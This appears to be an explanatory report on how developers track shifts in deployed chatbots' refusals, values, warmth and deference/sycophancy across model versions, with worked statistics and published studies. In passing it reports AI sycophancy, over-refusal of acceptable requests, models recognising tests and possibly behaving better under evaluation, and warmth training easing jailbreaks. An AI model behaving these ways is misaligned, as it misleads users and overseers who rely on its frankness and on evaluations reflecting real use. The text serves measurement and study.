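# Tracking changes in deployed models' normative behaviour across versions using usage data

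## What is tracked, and why a measured rate can move

Companies that run AI chatbots replace the underlying language model every few months, and the new model does not always behave like the old one. It may refuse requests that the old one fulfilled, or flatter people more. Developers look for these differences by analysing usage data in aggregate. Usage data are records of real conversations between users and a deployed model.

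Suppose a developer uses an automatic classifier to label a sample of conversations in which people ask for personal advice. The classifier detects flattery in 9% of them in the month before a release and 11% in the month after. This increase could have several causes, which the two rates alone can't distinguish. The new model may flatter users more. The release may have attracted more people with questions about their love lives, a subject on which the old model already flattered users often. Or the new model may write in a friendlier style that the classifier mislabels as flattery.

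### Four behaviours

Normative behaviour is the part of a model's conduct that involves a judgement of what is right or appropriate. It includes whether a model will help to forge a sick note, but not whether it adds up a column of figures correctly. Some developers publish the normative behaviour they want, as Anthropic does for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution*. Its aims include frankness and care without obsequiousness, and no "refuse-if-in-doubt" habit. Anthropic concedes there that Claude's actual behaviour may depart from these aims, which is a reason to measure it. The four kinds of normative behaviour that matter most when one version replaces another are refusals, value emphasis, warmth and deference.

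A refusal is a reply in which the model declines some or all of what the user asked. Suppose a user asks for a doctor's letter to give his employer, on the letterhead of a surgery that does not exist. The model won't write it, but offers to help him ask for leave honestly. That offer makes the reply harder to classify. OpenAI's (2025) specification for model behaviour provides for "refusal or safe completion" in response to certain categories of request. A safe completion helps as far as it safely can, and people counting refusals may disagree about whether to include it.

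Value emphasis is about which considerations a reply stresses. Suppose a woman asks whether her father, who has fallen twice, should move into a care home. One version of a model might write mostly about his safety and her exhaustion, and another mostly about what he wants. These replies differ in value emphasis, even though neither version refuses and both may be kind. In *Values in the Wild*, a study of real conversations with Claude, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. They judge this from the replies and make no claims about the model's inner workings.

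*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) uses a definition of warmth from social psychology: the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions, through signs of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. For example, if a man writes that he has failed his driving test for the third time and asks how soon he can book another, a warm reply commiserates before giving the waiting period, while a cool one gives only the waiting period.

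Deference means accommodating what the user wants or believes, whether or not that is warranted. Much of it is good service, as when a user asks for shorter paragraphs in a letter and the model shortens them. But a deferential model also leaves "accomodate" in the letter if the user says it is the right spelling. Sycophancy is the unwarranted kind of deference, agreement or praise that the merits do not support. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a classifier that scored sycophancy by whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

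A single reply can show one of these behaviours without another. A model may refuse to find a stranger's home address while being warm and sympathetic to the user who wants it. If a user wrongly insists that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067, the model may reply "Corrected." and change the date, which is completely deferential but not at all warm.

Deference and warmth also vary separately between versions. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, placed three Claude models on scales between opposed groups of values, one from deference to caution and another from warmth to rigor. Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward deference and warmth. Opus 4.6 also leaned toward deference, by 0.09 standard deviations from the average conversation, but toward rigor by 0.10. Anthropic notes that these differences are small compared with the variation between conversations, but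 a single score for pleasantness would have obscured the difference between the two models.

The four behaviours are not independent. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to write more warmly, and the share of wrong answers rose by about 7 percentage points on ordinary factual questions and by 11 points where the user had stated a false belief. Training for warmth therefore also made the models more deferential. A warmer tone does not have to have this effect. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 a warmer tone in August 2025, its internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, though nobody outside the company appears to have checked those tests. The evidence on refusals conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, whereas Cheung and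 Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that training for warmth made models easier to jailbreak (talk out of their safeguards). A developer that changes a model's tone therefore has reason to measure all four behaviours afterwards.

### The version and the system around it

A version is a named model release, and product names can be too coarse to identify one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two models, both named GPT-5, dated August 15 and October 3. On the same benchmark of mental health conversations, where higher is better, the August model scored 0.273 and the October model 0.926. OpenAI built the benchmark after the August launch and then ran it on the older model too. A rate computed from usage records labelled only "GPT-5" would average over both models.

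Users never interact with a model version on its own. It runs with a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation), filters, tools and the software that serves the replies. Changing any of these can alter what users see while the version stays the same. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI edited the system prompt of a sycophantic GPT-4o update the night before it began to withdraw the model, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

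A measured rate can drift even without a new model version. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic across successive models of the GPT-5 series. The median variation within one model's deployment exceeded the median variation between one deployment and the next. The order reversed only in the upper quarter of the range, so the largest movements did go with changes of model. The paper adds that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so the drift cannot all be attributed to users. Whatever the cause of the drift, a before-and-after difference of ordinary size is weak evidence about the model.

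### Real conversations and fixed questions

An alternative is to ask both versions the same questions, as outside researchers did with GPT-4 in 2023 and as developers do before a release. This has the great advantage of holding the questions constant, but it doesn't guarantee that they resemble what people ask.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists three weaknesses of conventional evaluations. A test set may miss whole kinds of misbehaviour. Its builders tend to choose prompts that have caused trouble before, so the results are little help in estimating how common the trouble is. Models can also often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations and 5.4% of those from real traffic. If a model behaves better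 when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

Another problem with tests of values, according to Huang and colleagues, is that most borrow their categories from human psychology, and a language model's score for "extraversion" is probably very little help to a developer in predicting how the model will answer someone whose marriage is failing.

Usage data show how a model behaves with real users, including behaviour that nobody thought to test for. But the data are incomplete. The ChatGPT sample of Williams and colleagues, for instance, leaves out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and everyone who withholds their data from model improvement. A bigger problem for comparing versions is that the mix of questions can change, and the behaviour depends heavily on the question. Huang and colleagues found that Claude disproportionately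 expressed "healthy boundaries" when people asked about relationships and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events. If users bring more history essays one month, the same model will express "historical accuracy" more often.

### The rate as a sum

A little notation makes the problem exact. Let x stand for a type of request, p_t(x) for the share of requests in period t that are of type x, and b_m(x) for how often version m shows the behaviour on requests of that type. The true rate for version m in period t is then

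R(m, t) = Σ_x p_t(x) · b_m(x)

which is an average of the version's behaviour on each type of request, weighted by how common each type is.

Anthropic's study of personal guidance indicates how much b varies with x. Among roughly 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, the classifier detected sycophancy in 9%. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the total, so they contributed 0.12 × 0.25, or 3 of the 9 percentage points. The other 88% of conversations must have averaged about 6.8% to contribute the remaining 6.

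Topic alone is too crude a choice of x. In the same study, sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back against Claude and in 9% of those where the user did not. Two people with the same question can therefore differ in how likely they are to get a sycophantic response, so the "type" of a request has to cover how people ask as well as what they ask about.

Nobody observes R directly. A judge, usually another language model, labels the conversations, and it makes mistakes in both directions. Let s be the share of flattering replies that it labels as flattering, and f the share of all other replies to which it gives that label wrongly. Leaving aside the luck of the sample, the recorded rate is

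Q = s · R + f · (1 − R)

Now let an old version serve period 1 and a new version period 2. Subtract the old true rate from the new one, then add and subtract a hypothetical rate, that of the old version on period 2's requests. The difference splits in two:

R(new, 2) − R(old, 1) = Σ_x p_2(x) · [b_new(x) − b_old(x)] + Σ_x [p_2(x) − p_1(x)] · b_old(x)

The first sum is the part of the change due to the model, since it is zero if both versions respond alike on every type of request. The second is the part due to the mix of requests, since it is zero if the mix stays the same. A change in s or f, which describe the measurement, can also move the recorded rate.

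Any one of them can raise a developer's measured rate from 9% to 11%. One is a large change in the model itself. In a hypothetical release based on Anthropic's figures, if the new version's rate on relationship questions rose from 25% to about 42% and nothing else changed, the overall rate would reach 11%.

The total also comes to about 11% (0.24 × 0.25 + 0.76 × 0.068) if the model stays the same but relationship questions grow from 12% to 24% of conversations. The mix of conversations does change in practice. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year before. Such changes make some published trends hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* reports a growing rate of conversations in which Claude might undermine a person's agency, most often with users who repeatedly bring it emotionally charged decisions.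 More such users would be enough to raise that rate, even if Claude answered each of them exactly as before.

Measurement error can change the recorded rate even when the true rate stays the same. Suppose a judge correctly labels 80% of flattering replies and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If the true rate is 9%, the judge records 9.0%, because its two errors happen to cancel. If the new version is more courteous but no more flattering, and the judge now wrongly flags 4% of the harmless replies, it records 10.8%. Switching judges between the two months can have the same effect, even if the developer releases nothing.

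A shift in the mix of requests can also hide a change in the model's behaviour. Suppose the new version halves the rate of sycophancy on relationship questions just as their share of requests doubles. The true overall rate falls from 9% to 8.2%, which many people would read as no real change, but the new version's rate is 3 points lower than the old version's would be on the new mix of requests.

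It is therefore more useful to compare how both versions would respond to the same requests. In the notation above, this means fixing one mix and applying each version's b to it. The result depends on which mix is chosen. The halving lowers the rate by 3 points on the new month's requests but only 1.5 on the old month's, where relationship questions were half as common. Williams and colleagues make the choice explicit by writing X → Y for version X answering requests from the deployment of version Y.

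A warmer model may attract more people with personal troubles, so the release itself can cause part of the shift in the mix of requests. That shift matters for judging the release as a whole, but it is different from a change in how the model answers the same person. To detect a change in the answers, a developer needs both versions' replies to the same message, and the records contain only one. The developer has to estimate the other reply from similar requests elsewhere in the data, or generate it by running the other version on the message.

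## Turning conversations into measures of values, warmth and deference

However a developer collects the two versions' replies, it has to record what each reply shows. This is difficult because values, warmth and deference are matters of interpretation. The conversations are also private, so employees can't simply read a few hundred thousand of them.

### From a private conversation to a count

Anthropic's solution is Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, a tool in which language models read the conversations and analysts see only summaries of groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe its design in *Clio*. Suppose a user writes that her brother Tom, who owns the only bakery in a small town, wants to borrow money for the third time, and asks how to say no.

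A program draws a random sample of conversations that includes hers. A model then answers a fixed list of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, about each conversation. Some are open-ended, such as what the user wanted, and some have a fixed set of answers, such as whether the assistant pushed back. For the open-ended ones, the model writes a short summary, with instructions to omit private details. Here it might write "the user wants help refusing a relative's request for a loan", which leaves out Tom, the bakery and the town.

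The tool converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm called k-means then divides the summaries into groups, and the summary about the loan might be grouped with those of other family quarrels about money. The tool discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final automated audit removes any group whose description still contains private information. Analysts see the titles, descriptions and counts.

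The tool tallies answers to fixed-choice questions without grouping them, and dividing a tally by the number of conversations gives a rate that a developer can compare across versions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) recommends using these tallies to estimate how common something is. It recommends using the open-ended groups only to see what it consists of, because two runs on the same data produce different groups. If a group titled "excessive praise" grows from 300 conversations to 400 after a release, the algorithm may only have drawn the group's boundary in a different place.

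The privacy protections seem to work fairly well, although they have no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues ran an automated auditor over 5,000 conversations and found private information in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. In 2026 Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from material it was about to publish. They failed to identify any users but linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially as a result.

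Larger minimum group sizes make rare behaviour harder to track. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group too small to keep. With that cut-off and a sample of 100,000 conversations, a habit that appeared 40 times with the old version and 60 times with the new one would be reported only for the new version, so it would seem to be new.

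Aggregation also limits the comparisons analysts can make later. Huang and colleagues, who used Clio's framework for *Values in the Wild*, could relate only two attributes of a conversation at a time. They could count how often Claude expressed "efficiency" when the user did, but not how this differed between supportive and resistant replies. To find out, they drew another 1.5 million conversations, sorted them by type of reply and ran the rest of the extraction separately on each type. A developer that wants to compare versions within each topic and language therefore has to plan that breakdown before running the analysis.

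Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations to the right category, but the categories were topics, so this result is little evidence that it can classify values accurately. Anthropic warns that judgements of the model's behaviour were not validated in that work, and that the published figures should not be cited in support of them. A study of values therefore needs its own accuracy checks.

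### Extracting values from replies

Huang and colleagues started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of these did not call for value judgements, so a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, graded each conversation from 1 (purely objective) to 4 (purely subjective). Asking for the capital of France is a 1, and asking whether to become a vegetarian is a 4. The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) graded 3 or 4.

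Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in Claude's side of each conversation, using labels of one to four words, or "none" if it found no values. If a user complains that her job doesn't suit her and Claude suggests ways to reshape the role, the label might be "personal agency". If Claude suggests treating the job as a chance to learn, it might be "professional growth". The exercise produced 3,307 distinct values in total, and each conversation had an average of four.

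Claude doesn't have to mention a value in either of those replies. The researchers inferred values from conduct because they wanted to capture the considerations that shape everyday replies, which a model seldom states. They drew on revealed preference theory, the economic idea that people's choices show what they want. For example, a model that sets out three sides of a dispute shows fairness without using the word. Inferring values from conduct affects the results a good deal. "Helpfulness" was the most common value inferred this way, but it was slightly less common than "intellectual honesty" among the values Claude stated outright.

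For users, they counted only explicitly stated values. This was to protect privacy, since guessing what people care about from their choices is intrusive in a way that guessing about Claude is not. In the paper's example, a user choosing between a resort and a campground for a reunion mentions the prices and says he wants to strengthen family bonds. "Family bonds" counts, but a concern for relatives who can't afford the resort does not, because he never states it.

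Because of this difference in rules, the extraction found no user values in 54.9% of conversations and no model values in only 1.4%, so the two figures can't be compared. The stricter rule for users also makes deference harder to detect. For example, someone who pastes in the first chapter of his novel is often hoping for praise. If he doesn't say so and the model gushes over the chapter, the extraction records the model's enthusiasm but no user value that the model could have deferred to.

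Six annotators checked the results by hand. On 80 conversations they accepted the labels for Claude's values 98.8% of the time, which is 79 out of 80, and the labels for users' values 93.8% of the time. On another 90 they found that the filter had put 97.8% on the right side of the line between objective and subjective and had given 94.4% exactly the right grade. (The paper's main text quotes the accuracy of the filter as 94%.)

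These scores are good, but the test was fairly lenient. The annotators thought about which values they would have listed and then decided whether the model's list covered them, which is an easier standard than matching labels that people wrote blind. The authors acknowledge that they did not measure whether two annotators would agree. The sample was also small. Eighty conversations with about four values each give some 320 labels, so the annotators can't have seen most of the 3,307 values even once. The check supports the method in general, but it is weak evidence about any one value that a developer might want to track across versions.

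It is also hard to decide whose value is being recorded. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, the extraction may record "religious devotion". That fits the paper's definition, since devotion did guide the reply, but the paper expresses doubt that devotion belongs to Claude in the same way as honesty does. The counts therefore mix values that the model brings to a conversation with values that it expresses because the user's request calls for them.

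### From 3,307 values to four axes

Three-quarters of the values in *Values in the Wild* each occurred less than 0.04% of the time, too rarely to compare versions usefully value by value. Anthropic's July 2026 study therefore merged values with similar meanings by hand into a list of 339. It then sampled 309,815 conversations about subjective tasks, split equally across three models and 20 languages, or about 5,000 for each pairing of model and language. A judge marked each value as present or absent in each conversation. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

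Each conversation is now a row of 339 ones and zeros. Dimensionality reduction replaces the 339 columns with a few new columns that preserve as much of the difference between rows as possible. Anthropic's post does not name the specific technique it used. The example below applies principal component analysis, the best-known such technique, to six invented conversations and four values.

| Conversation | Encouragement | Positivity | Accuracy | Rigor | Score |
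|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Praises a beginner's watercolour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2. Cheers on a nervous runner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 3. Checks the sums in a business plan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4. Finds a gap in a legal argument | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5. Praises an essay and corrects its dates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Suggests a name for a cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every value here is present in exactly half of the six conversations, so the correlation between two values is the number of conversations where they match (both present or both absent) minus the number where they differ, all divided by six. Encouragement and positivity always match, so their correlation is +1. Encouragement and accuracy match only in conversations 5 and 6, so their correlation is (2 − 4)/6, or −1/3.

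Principal component analysis looks for the set of weights that makes the weighted total vary as much as possible from one conversation to the next, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The best weights here are +½ for encouragement and positivity and −½ for accuracy and rigor:

score = ½ (encouragement + positivity − accuracy − rigor)

The algorithm puts encouragement and positivity at one end of the axis because they occur together, and accuracy and rigor at the other end because they tend to occur when the first two don't. It has no information about what the words mean, so a person then looks at the two ends and names the axis "warmth against rigor".

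The scores in the last column have a variance of 4/6, or 2/3. The four original columns each have a variance of ¼, for a total of 1, so this single axis captures 67% of the variation. A second axis, with a weight of +½ on all four values, captures the remaining third. It separates the essay, where the judge found all four values, from the cat, where it found none.

Anthropic kept four axes. These are the values that contribute most to each end:

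| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference against caution | accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences, engagement | responsible communication, responsibility, responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth against rigor | positive framing, warmth, positivity, encouragement | rigor, accuracy, transparency, efficiency |
| Depth against brevity | nuance, depth and substance, user empowerment, critical thinking | brevity, respect for preferences, compliance, accommodation |
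| Candor against execution | intellectual honesty, honesty, intellectual humility, transparency | results orientation, optimization, action orientation, order |

A model's position on an axis is the average score of its conversations, measured in standard deviations from the mean of the whole sample. Before comparing models, Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

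Some values count toward more than one axis. Accommodation and respect for preferences count toward both deference and brevity, so a version that becomes more inclined to do just what the user asked can move on both axes. Transparency counts toward both rigor and candor. Anyone using these scores should therefore check which values changed before relying on an axis's name to interpret a shift.

Anthropic is somewhat reassured that the axes match what its staff and users already thought of the three models, for example that Sonnet 4.6 is warm. The match suggests that the scores aren't arbitrary, but as The Decoder points out, Anthropic supplied those descriptions itself, so this is not an independent check.

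### What an axis score leaves out

An axis score is relative, so it can fall even when the model is as warm as before. Suppose a new version answers the beginner with the watercolour just as encouragingly and positively as the old one, but also points out accurately that the horizon slopes. The score falls from +1 to +½, or to 0 if the judge also finds rigor in the reply. On a chart, the new version would wrongly look less warm. The replies about the essay and the cat show the same problem, since both score 0 but only one was warm.

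How often this matters depends on whether the two ends of an axis exclude each other. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's data more warmth tended to come with less rigor, and more deference with less caution. But depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution, so a shift on either of those axes is harder to interpret. An easy safeguard, since the necessary labels already exist, is to publish the share of conversations that contain each group of values next to the axis score. Readers could then easily recognise a version that has added rigor without losing warmth.

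The zero point is also relative, because it is the average of three models across 20 equally weighted languages. That is not the average of what users receive. If Anthropic added a much warmer fourth model to the sample, the other three would score as cooler without having changed. A developer tracking its models over several years would need to fix the axes and baseline once and score every later version against them.

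The labels also don't record intensity, because they mark each value only as present or absent. One "well done" counts as much as a page of compliments. This is a weakness in a measure of warmth, since a version that moved from brief praise to lengthy praise would feel very different to users but could have the same score. A judge that marks which values appear in a transcript measures something narrower than warmth as Ibrahim and colleagues define it.

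According to The Decoder, the four axes together capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values that remains after controlling for task, topic and user values. This share is small, but it is much larger than the roughly 1.2% (4/339) that any four axes would capture if the 339 values were equally common and occurred independently of one another. The axes therefore reflect real patterns in how Claude's values occur together.

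The larger concern for comparing versions is that the other 85% may include differences between them. The method chooses axes that separate conversations, and these may not be the ones that best separate an old model from a new one. Most of the 339 values have very little influence on any axis, and on each of the four axes roughly 250 to 280 contribute less than the average. A new version could, for example, become much less attentive to patients' right to make their own decisions and hardly move on any axis. Anthropic also looked at the individual values on which its models differed most, but a developer who relied on the axes alone would miss such changes.

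### Deference and sycophancy

A deference score can't show whether the deference was warranted. If a user asks the model to make his best man's speech less formal and it does so, the judge may well record "accommodation" and "respect for preferences". It may record the same two values if he insists that the guests will like a cruel joke about the bride and the model leaves it in. Both replies would then get the same deference score, even though the first is good service and the second is sycophantic.

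The opposite end of the deference axis is also a poor match for sycophancy, because it consists of caution about risk and harm, whereas the opposite of sycophancy is frank disagreement, which often has nothing to do with risk. A model that tells a bad poet he is ready to publish has flattered him without ignoring any danger. Its reply would probably be labelled "encouragement" and "positive framing", which belong to the warmth axis. A model that calls a reckless investment brilliant and then adds a paragraph of standard warnings might score near the middle of the deference axis, despite the flattery.

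*Values in the Wild* has two other measures that come close to deference, with the same limitation. One labels how Claude responded to the user's values, from strong support to strong resistance. Claude gave strong or mild support in nearly 45% of conversations and resisted in 5.4%. Annotators agreed with this label less often (90%) than with the others, partly because they found it hard to separate enthusiastic support from ordinary helpfulness. The judge also tended to record strong support when the user had only asked for a persuasive text, such as a social media post.

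The other is mirroring, where the same value appears on both sides of the conversation. When the user showed a value, Claude mirrored it in 20.1% of supportive conversations, compared with 1.2% of those in which it strongly resisted. Mirroring may be innocent, since a user who says he wants clarity should get a clear answer. Huang and colleagues leave the question of how much of it is sycophancy to later research.

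For a developer worried about flattery, the deference axis is no substitute for a direct sycophancy classifier like the one in Anthropic's study of personal guidance. The classifier is clearly the better measure because it targets sycophancy itself and shouldn't penalise a model for loosening up a speech when a user asks.

Whether a model is wrong to agree with a user is harder to judge from a transcript than whether it gives way under pressure. Suppose a man writes that his wife is being unreasonable about money, and the model agrees. Whether she is unreasonable depends on facts that only the couple know, and the judge has only his side of the story. But if the model first says that he should show his wife the bank statements, then drops the idea after he repeats himself more angrily, the transcript contains all the evidence the judge needs to conclude that the model gave way.

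The wording of the question can also inflate the result, for example by requiring Claude to name a fault in every conversation. Anthropic reports that Claude, when asked to characterise conversations, tends to name a problem even where there is hardly one, and that descriptions of groups can present ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". In a pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the University of Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made the descriptions misleading. It advises including an explicit option such as "nothing notable", or running a separate classifier first and describing only the conversations it flags.

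The deference and sycophancy measures are most useful when applied to the same conversations. If a new version scores higher on deference but not on sycophancy, it has most likely become better at doing what people ask. If sycophancy rises while deference doesn't change, the developer has a problem that the deference score alone would not have revealed.

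## Measuring refusals: what counts as one, and out of what

Models usually decline requests in plain words, which makes refusals look easier to count than flattery. But a developer still has to decide whether to count replies that decline and also give some help, and what to divide the count by. Either decision can make a new version appear to refuse less even if it gives users no more of what they asked for.

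### One request, several rates

Suppose a landlord attaches a lease and asks for a letter that demands two months' overdue rent and warns the tenant that he will change the locks on Friday. Locking a tenant out like this is illegal in many places. In a full refusal, the model declines and gives no other help. In partial compliance, it delivers a recognisable part of what he asked for, such as the demand without the threat. In a redirection, it declines to write the letter but gives safer help, such as explaining how to apply to a court for an eviction. In an inability, it doesn't write the letter because it can't open the lease.

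Now suppose that two versions of the model each answer this request 100 times, with these invented results:

| Reply | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | 40 | 10 |
| Redirection to the court procedure | 10 | 40 |
| Partial compliance (no threat) | 20 | 20 |
| Inability to open the lease | 10 | 10 |
| The whole letter | 20 | 20 |

The refusal rate depends on the coding rule:

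| What counts as a refusal | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusals only | 40% | 10% |
| Any reply containing none of the letter | 60% | 60% |
| The same, leaving out inability | 50% | 50% |
| Anything short of the whole letter, leaving out inability | 70% | 70% |

A developer that counts only full refusals would report that they had fallen by three-quarters. The landlord may well find the court procedure useful, but the new version is no more likely to write his letter.

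Published studies differ in the same way. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judges a reply only by whether it delivered what the user requested, regardless of how the model describes what it is doing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats everything short of full compliance as a form of refusal. *WildGuard* (2024), which presents an open moderation tool, counts a reply that refuses part of a request as a refusal, but not one that refuses and then complies, or one that complies with a warning.

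The same label can also have two meanings. Zheng and colleagues use "partial compliance" for a deliberately vague or incomplete reply that doesn't state a refusal, such as general remarks about tenants who fall behind. Li and colleagues would probably code those remarks as non-compliance, because they aren't part of the letter.

Refusals due to inability need their own code because they aren't normative behaviour. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) makes this distinction. If the landlord's next model can open attachments, it will no longer give the 10 replies about the lease, and a refusal rate that includes them may fall even though the model's standards are the same. Models don't always give a reason for refusing. When Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, only 1% of the refusals cited inability, but 23% gave no reason. Inability is presumably more common in everyday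 use, where people ask for live prices or ask the model to open a file.

Counting refusals by their wording is unreliable because the wording changes between versions. More than 90% of refusals to these prompts by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 included an apology, compared with at most 4% for models released in early 2026. Searching for "I'm sorry" would therefore make refusals seem to have almost disappeared. A language model is a better judge, but it is less reliable on some labels than others. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human label on compliance for 95 of 100 replies, but on whether a refusal came with safer help it agreed only 83% of the time. The shift from full refusal to redirection is therefore one of the harder changes to measure.

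OpenAI also made this change on purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier models such as o3 learned either to comply or to refuse. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a training reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a curt refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. If the model can't safely do what the user asked, it can still get a high reward by offering constructive alternatives.

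In one example, a user asks for exact electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge remotely. The older model, o3, supplied them. GPT-5 declined, but referred the user to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. Neither reply is a full refusal, so a count of full refusals would not show that GPT-5 withheld the specifications o3 had provided.

### The denominator

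The simplest refusal rate divides refusals by all requests. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 risky requests and none of 900 harmless ones, a rate of 2%. If harmless requests double to 1,800, the rate falls to about 1.1%, even though the model responds to each kind of request as before.

Dividing by risky requests alone solves this problem, but the rate then depends on how the developer scores risk. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether users leave after a refusal, partly using records from WildChat, a free public chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. A fixed snapshot of GPT-4o refused in 4.2% of its replies in general traffic and 10.4% in a second sample, which was limited to conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool. For GPT-4o-mini, the two figures were 5.7% and 5.4%, so there is no standard way to convert one rate into the other.

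The measured refusal rate depends heavily on the cut-off score. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused about 16% of opening messages that scored above 0.01, but 42% of those in the top band, which started at 0.57. A low cut-off also includes many harmless requests. In Kireyev's data, a request for Python code to "destroy world" and an exam question about the facial nerve both scored about 0.012.

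A developer comparing versions should apply the same scoring tool and cut-off to both, and score only what the user wrote. If the score also covered the reply, a refusal could make a conversation look less risky, enough to drop it from the denominator.

Even with a fixed cut-off, the refusal rate depends on whether the developer counts replies or requests. In the risk-selected sample, GPT-4o refused in 10.4% of all its replies but 13.0% of its first replies. Across the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, about 78% of users' next non-blank messages after a refusal repeated the request or tried to get round the refusal. Counting every reply can therefore record one user's request several times. Counting only first replies avoids this, but misses requests that become risky later in the conversation.

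### Acceptable and unacceptable requests

A novelist who asks how Victorian poisoners were caught and a man who asks how to poison his wife may both get a high risk score. An improved version should refuse fewer requests like the novelist's without refusing fewer like the husband's. A single rate can't show whether it does. In this invented example, three versions each receive 800 acceptable requests and 200 unacceptable ones:

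| | Old version | New version A | New version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 80 (10%) | 40 (5%) | 120 (15%) |
| Refusals of unacceptable requests | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) | 80 (40%) |
| All refusals | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

Version A is better than the old version in both respects and version B is worse in both, but all three have the same overall refusal rate of 20%.

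Separating the two groups requires judging each request. Yuan and colleagues had a model sort about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, based on the prompt alone. Dual-use requests look legitimate but could do harm if answered in enough detail. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier leaned towards caution and labelled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. If a new version rightly helped with those prompts, it would appear to refuse fewer malicious ones, and a real improvement could look like a lapse.

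Dual-use requests fit badly into a table of refusals because the best reply is often partial help. Scoring each reply to these requests for safety and helpfulness, as Yuan and colleagues did, is more informative.

The line between acceptable and unacceptable can also move when the developer's policy changes. OpenAI's older policy led models to refuse prompts that sought anything close to advice on wrongdoing. Under the newer one, the test is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, and models may give a broad overview of the methods that car thieves commonly use. If the policy changed between two months and a developer labelled each month's conversations under the policy then in force, a refusal to discuss car theft would count as correct in the first month and excessive in the second. To compare the two months, the developer needs to relabel the older conversations under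 the newer policy.

### Refusals from outside the model

Sometimes a separate safety filter blocks a request before it reaches the model. Li and colleagues left these cases, 2% of their harmful prompts, out of their analysis of how models refuse.

A developer who leaves out requests blocked by a filter can create a false trend. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 risky requests, and the developer then adds a filter that blocks 40 of those 60 before they reach the model. The model now receives 60 requests and refuses 20, so its refusal rate drops from 60% to 33%, but users still get 60 refusals per 100 requests. To report both the model's rate and the rate users experience, the developer has to log whether each refusal came from the model or a filter.

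Filters and refusals can affect the labelling too. Li and colleagues' judge refused to classify 0.5% of the replies. In Kireyev's study, OpenAI's content filter rejected some requests to the judge, so a second judge labelled those replies instead. The two judges agreed on 89% of the first replies that both had labelled. A developer that dropped unlabelled conversations would probably lose some of its riskiest ones.

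### Refusals across eight model releases

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, measured how refusals changed between model versions from four companies. Professional red teamers (people who try to provoke a model into misbehaving) wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half were text only, and the other half paired the same attacks with images. The researchers gave every prompt to four models and later to their successors, with no follow-up messages.

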